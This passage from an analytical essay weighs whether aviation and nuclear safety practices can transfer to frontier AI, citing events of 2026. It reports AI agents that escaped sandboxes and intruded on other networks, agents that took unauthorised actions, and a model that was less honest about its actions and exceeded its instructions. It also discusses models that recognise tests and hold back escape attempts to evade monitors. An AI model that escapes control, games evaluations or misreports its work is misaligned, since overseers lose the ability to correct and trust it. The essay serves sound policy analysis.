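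Billions of requests for recipes or homework help hardly test a safeguard against deliberate harm, because an attacker looks for the rare input that defeats it and then uses that input repeatedly. Similarly, a model that misbehaves only when it has access to valuable systems might never do so in an ordinary conversation. Developers need evidence from use with the same access, but far fewer people use AI that way.

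### Seven weeks at the top

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into an index of AI capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and a model held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The median stay at the top is seven weeks, which is long enough for METR to measure a model's time horizon, since that takes at least one or two weeks. Hong and colleagues ran their trial for eight weeks and published it almost 34 weeks after it started, nearly five times the median stay. Two newer models came out before the trial ended, and the researchers added them to the AI group's choices. By contrast, airlines have flown the A320 and its successors since 1988.

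Evidence about a model keeps some value after seven weeks, because the model can remain in use after it loses the lead. Successive models from one developer may also have much in common. But experience with earlier designs, which Downer credits for the reliability of airliners, applies to a new design only if engineers can identify what has changed. AI developers know how they changed the training, but cannot list every way the new model will behave differently.

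Frontier AI development may be speeding up. In November 2026, METR reported on its 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says all three were better than any public model and warns that faster cycles leave less time to check each model before it helps build the next.

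A billion members of the public use AI, but their use provides no direct experience of these three models, which Anthropic's staff were already working with. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

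## What the older cases imply for frontier AI

Some researchers want AI developers to borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power. They point out that those industries also began with weak safety evidence and found ways to improve it. Sceptics doubt that methods built for aircraft and reactors will work on a machine that may resist its overseers and changes every few months.

### Arguments for borrowing

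*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to train and otherwise develop, as well as to deploy. It suggests safety cases as one way to do this. Covering development looks sensible after 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during evaluations rather than while working for customers.

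Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI safety cases proposed so far leave out much of established practice. A developer that starts from its existing tests instead of a list of hazards can argue only about the hazards those tests measure.

Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to answer four questions that engineers ask about flight controls: what the system is, how good it has to be, how its importance should affect the way it is built, and how much to trust it. They worry that developers define the system too narrowly. If developers count only the model as the system, their safety case can omit the network around it. In September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet through a flaw in the network around it.

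In January 2025 Simpson, Ortega and Trager drew eight lessons for AI from voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power. The best-known nuclear example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and rates them, and a poor rating can raise the owner's insurance premium. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. But these companies compete directly and American regulators do not license their models, whereas the utilities rarely competed with one another, knew that an accident at any plant could close them all, and had a regulator that could shut them down.

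### Where the comparison is weakest

An AI model might behave well only while people are checking it, a risk that does not arise when inspecting a pipe for cracks. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. University researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose and could eventually explain it, but a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

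Security engineers plan for opponents. The NRC requires American nuclear plants to have defenses against a specified group of attackers, and it stages mock attacks to test the guards. Similarly, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape their training environment or reach the internet. However, mock attackers have no reason to hold back, while a model with the goal of escaping later might hold back during a test. This possibility weakens the evidence from tests and operating records more than it weakens physical barriers. The extra circuits on the Therac-20 would have stopped the beam regardless of what the software did. Similarly, a model cannot send messages over a cable that isn't connected, even if it has the goal of escaping.

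Copies of a model can also fail together. Older industries have had the same problem, from pumps that shared a switchboard to the cracks that shut down 12 French reactors. They responded by combining safeguards of different kinds, which is harder when a skilled opponent is looking for the gaps. Suppose a sealed test environment stops 99% of a model's escape attempts and a monitor catches 99%. If the two fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unnoticed. But the attempts that get past the test environment are probably the cleverest. If the monitor misses a fifth of those, one attempt in 500 succeeds unnoticed.

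The first serious AI accident might also leave nobody able to learn from it. The atomic bomb is a precedent for this risk, unlike the Comet and Challenger. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that burning air would lose energy too fast to keep burning, and in July 1945 they set off the first bomb. They could rely on a well-tested theory of how atomic nuclei react, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a trained model will behave. Even good theory can lead to wrong predictions. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

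Developers cannot learn from a catastrophe that allows no recovery, but they can study precursors such as the intrusion at Hugging Face, as nuclear regulators study near misses.

Rapid change has a clearer precedent in American nuclear reactors, which in the 1960s grew larger than any with an operating record. The large reactors could fail in a way that small ones could not, which supports the worry that a new level of AI capability can bring a new kind of failure. But engineers knew how large a reactor would be before building it, whereas AI developers do not know precisely what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

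### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more practical objection in January 2025. He estimated a less than 20% chance that companies would succeed in making "high-assurance" safety cases if AI that surpasses the best human experts arrived within four years. Such a case would have to show that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

He suggested a threshold of 0.25% total risk over a company's lifetime, which he guessed would be roughly acceptable under most people's values, though he had some sympathy for 1%. If a company trained 20 generations of models and divided the 0.25% equally among them, each generation could carry a risk of about 1 in 8,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating a risk that low from a track record alone would take 24,000 comparable generations without a catastrophe, so the case for safety would have to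 rest almost entirely on argument and other kinds of evidence.

Greenblatt doubted that developers could get that evidence in time. They would have to protect their models from theft by the most capable governments and rule out scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence would look favourable enough to lower his own estimate of the probability of scheming to about 3%, which is still 12 times the threshold.

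Greenblatt expected companies to deploy such systems anyway. A pause long enough to make the case for safety might last many years, and a company that paused would lose its place at the frontier. A relatively careful company might also reduce the total risk by staying in the race and using its models to protect against less careful rivals. He thought such a company probably should continue. The weakness of this argument is that every company can use it, and he expected the less responsible ones to do so. Justice Douglas had feared similar momentum in the Fermi reactor case.

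Later events partly support the forecast. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause when safety lagged. But Greenblatt had also written that few companies would even say publicly that slowing down might be good, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both said so. Both had also paused some work, though for weeks rather than the years he was writing about.

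### OpenAI and Anthropic from September to November 2026

Around the beginning of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after its agents took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator known as Roon, who welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

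OpenAI paused again after an agent got through the network flaw on 20 September. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

On 28 September, during that halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability made it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This explanation is incomplete, because airliners are complex too, and their builders achieve some of that rigour by changing designs slowly. An AI company can also choose how soon to move to the next level, although competition from rivals makes it hard to wait.

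The guidelines included human and AI review of training data and tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that following the whole list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

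The same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. A safety process that stops a product is at least stronger than one that issued written waivers for the Shuttle's booster joints. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the decision was normal business because users would not have liked the model. The decision therefore shows little about what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

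By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. On 30 November it proposed industry standards with two principles. AI should surpass people only within limits that can be revised, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could monitor the model. The proposal does not define an acceptable level of risk, which a safety demonstration needs.

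OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same score and very different abilities. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them.

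Anthropic made its announcement a few hours before OpenAI did. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which illustrates Greenblatt's point about theft. Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments before training or internal use and let regulators block either one.

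### Whether the limits are premature or self-serving

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to a report of accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were slowing AI progress, under a headline about whether the motive was safety or control of the market. Suspicion about market control is reasonable, because strict standards cost a small newcomer proportionally more than an established company, and a company that has paused benefits if its rivals must pause too. OpenAI itself cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common rules.

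A company can have a selfish motive and still be right. General Electric stood to save money when it attacked the AEC's containment rules in the 1960s, but the accident at Three Mile Island showed that its warning about the agency neglecting small accidents was correct. The AI proposals are better judged by whether outsiders can check compliance than by the motives behind them, and outsiders can't check compliance using perplexity scores from a company's private code.

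The limits could also be premature, because nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous. A threshold set too low would needlessly delay useful products. Biologists had the same problem in 1975 and began with strict containment that they later relaxed. OpenAI could relax its limits in the same way, but a funding agency enforced the biologists' limits, and OpenAI does not specify who would enforce its own.

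Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards, arguing that OpenAI will not stop by itself. Mowshowitz reports doubts about the case's legal merit.

### Which practices could transfer

Outside investigators were decisive in several of the older cases, and AI companies now let some in. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months, with access to training data and monitoring records, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of assessors but says they get less than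 the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo also depends on OpenAI's invitation, whereas American air crash investigators can demand evidence by law.

Sharing incident data requires people to report their own mistakes. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots since 1976 and removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies have published accounts of some of their worst incidents, but they have no common system for reporting minor ones, and an admission may be used against them in a lawsuit.

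According to IT之家, OpenAI has built an emergency system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. The system works through the company's own computers, so it could not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere. A stop command could also come too late, as closing the valves did at Macondo.

Slowing down is the hardest practice to copy. Anthropic's delay of about six weeks would have been too short to run the biology trial with novices.

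| Historical practice | Condition it needs | Whether frontier AI meets it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged exposure, as in Apollo's test flights | A failure at one stage does little harm, and behaviour at that stage predicts behaviour at the next | Partly. OpenAI reviews safety between stages, but agents have escaped during testing and training, and models may behave differently when they have more access |
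| Independent investigation, as after the Challenger accident | Access to the evidence and freedom to publish | Partly. Outside assessors have access, but by invitation and with redactions |
| Shared incident data, as in aviation | People notice failures, can report them safely and count them in the same way | Mostly not. Companies disclose selected incidents without a common count of tests |
| Slower design change, as with airliners | Enough time to learn from one version before the next, and rivals who also wait | No. The pauses lasted weeks, and no binding rule covers competitors |
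| Proven emergency measures, such as capping stacks | Tests under the conditions of a real emergency | Partly. A developer can stop models on its own computers, but nobody has shown how to recover a copy that has left them |
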